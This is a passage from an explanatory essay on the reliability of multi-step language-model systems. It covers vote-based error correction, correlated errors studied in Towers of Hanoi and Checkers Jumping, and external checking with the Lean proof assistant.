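| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer but adds only about one call per step. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a lead of 3. By the formula, that lead gives at least a 95% chance of success if calls are wrong less than 0.36% of the time. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

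The designers had already split the puzzle into single moves, and every prompt contained the rule for choosing the next one, so the model did not have to work out how to solve it. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. In terms of the product formula, the split was certain to be valid and there was almost nothing to synthesise. The result shows that voting can make a known procedure reliable over a million steps, but not that a model can find such a procedure.

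Exact matching also becomes impractical for longer answers. At 99% accuracy per move, a call that returns 500 moves gets them all right only 0.7% of the time, so collecting three matching correct answers would take hundreds of calls. A parent that writes a report from its subanswers has a similar problem, because two good reports will almost never match word for word.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a recursive version in which the model had to find the splits itself. Some calls proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and other calls voted on the proposals. The program also voted on the solutions to the smallest problems and on each combined answer. With a depth limit of five, GPT-4.1-mini multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% on six-digit numbers once the votes were large enough. The test was preliminary, and there are familiar,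 easy ways to divide multiplication. Still, it shows that voting can work in a tree where a model chooses the splits.

### Errors that all the copies make

One step in the Towers of Hanoi run took 18 votes, far more than any other. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg. Some calls moved disk 13 instead, because they read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end and treated disk 14 as the top disk. These calls wrote the new position in two different ways, which split the votes for the wrong move, and the right answer won.

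If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. This happened on many more steps when the program repaired badly formatted answers before counting them. It happened less often when the program discarded those answers, which suggests that the format check helped mainly by removing errors that shared a cause.

Voting makes the most common answer more likely to win, so extra votes make the result worse when that answer is wrong. If a call gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by 3 votes selects the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of 10 lowers that to 2%.

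Suppose the model is usually wrong in the same way on a share *h* of all steps, and these hard steps occur at random. The probability that a task of *N* steps contains none of them is (1 − h)<sup>N</sup>, which is roughly the highest success rate voting can reach. In the tree of depth 5 with a 1% error rate per call, suppose half the errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong. Unlimited voting would then raise success from 2.6% to only about 16%, compared with almost 100% if all the errors were independent.

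In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such hard steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping them along a line with one empty cell. As in MAKER, each call made a single move, and the prompt explained the right strategy. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any one step. In Checkers Jumping with 12 or more checkers of each colour, its error rate was near zero on most steps but above 50% on a few.

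The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle. The vote required a lead of 3. The last column shows results for a method that Pushkin and Abbé designed for hard steps.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

LEAD samples the next move from the model several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they differ, LEAD has the model write out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, then takes a vote on the disputed move.

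The earlier starting position matters because a step can be hard in one context and easy in another. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when it had to write that move first, but every time when it started two moves earlier. Without votes from the earlier position, o4-mini's success with 13 checkers fell from 76% to zero. Giving each call minimal context avoids contamination but can leave every copy stuck on the same step.

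The method still fails if all the first answers make the same mistake. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers to 70 to make this less likely. The model then solved the puzzle 80% of the time, but each solution used about 44 million tokens, 21 times as many as ordinary voting. They also found that different models tend to struggle with different steps, so mixing models in a vote might help, but they did not test this.

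### Correlation can help the tree and hurt the vote

Correlated errors make majority votes less reliable, but they also make it more likely that every call is right. Suppose three calls are each right 90% of the time. If they err independently, at least two are right 97% of the time and all three are right 73% of the time. If they always err together, both figures are 90%.

A tree's error rate also depends on which calls err together. Errors can cluster among copies that answer the same subquestion, or among different subquestions in the same run. The table adds voting to the earlier tree of 40 calls, where each call is right 99% of the time on average and every call must be right. Code counts the votes.

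| How errors fall | One run per call | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 67% | 99% |
| All copies fail on the same 1% of subquestions | 67% | 67% |
| Every call fails on the same 1% of root questions | 99% | 99% |

In the second row, voting triples the compute without lowering the failure rate. In the third, the tree is already as reliable as a single call, and voting can't improve it. A low failure rate in a large tree could therefore mean either that its calls rarely err or that their errors fall on the same few root questions. Running each call several times on the same input would help distinguish these cases, because voting removes only the errors that vary between runs.

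### Checks from outside the model

Many of o4-mini's mistakes on the hard steps of Checkers Jumping came when a red checker joined a long row of other red ones. The model wrote down one too few, so the board was one cell short. Every copy of the model might make this mistake, but code that counted the cells would reject every such board. Pushkin and Abbé ruled out external tools because they were testing what the models could do unaided.

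A vote succeeds only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, but a perfect checker needs only one right answer. If a call is right 10% of the time and its wrong answers agree, a large vote will almost always fail. But 44 independent attempts will include at least one right answer 99% of the time, and the checker can pick it out.

The answers that an imperfect checker accepts are less reliable on harder questions. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model gets a question right 99% of the time, only 0.01% of accepted answers are wrong. If it gets the question right 10% of the time, about 8% are wrong. A checker that is another copy of the model may also accept the mistakes that the other copies tend to make.

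A strict checker can help keep errors out of a long derivation, as shown by a recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified it as correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

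If errors on each line were independent and nothing caught them, a 90% chance of a correct proof would require an error rate of about one in 160 million lines. With a checker, the model can be wrong far more often, because it can retry a rejected step.

Lean's checker also has little in common with a language model, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel tests each step of a proof against the rules of logic. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

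A Lean proof can have the same structure as a call tree, with the theorem as the root question and its lemmas, the smaller results it rests on, as the subquestions. Lean's kernel rejects a lemma whose proof is faulty, which corresponds to catching a wrong subanswer. It also rejects the proof of the theorem if the lemmas are not enough to establish it, which catches bad splits and faulty synthesis. But it can't check whether the formal theorem means what people intended. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the verifiers therefore had to confirm separately that the proof was of the original conjecture.

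Most subquestions have no formal statement to check an answer against. In the quiz task, code can confirm that a child returned one label for each of its hundred questions and used only the six permitted labels. It can't decide whether "Who founded Rome?" is "about places", because that depends on what the phrase means in the root's request. In the contract review, code can confirm that a clause quoted by a child appears in the contract, but the answer would still pass if the child missed a more dangerous clause on the next page.
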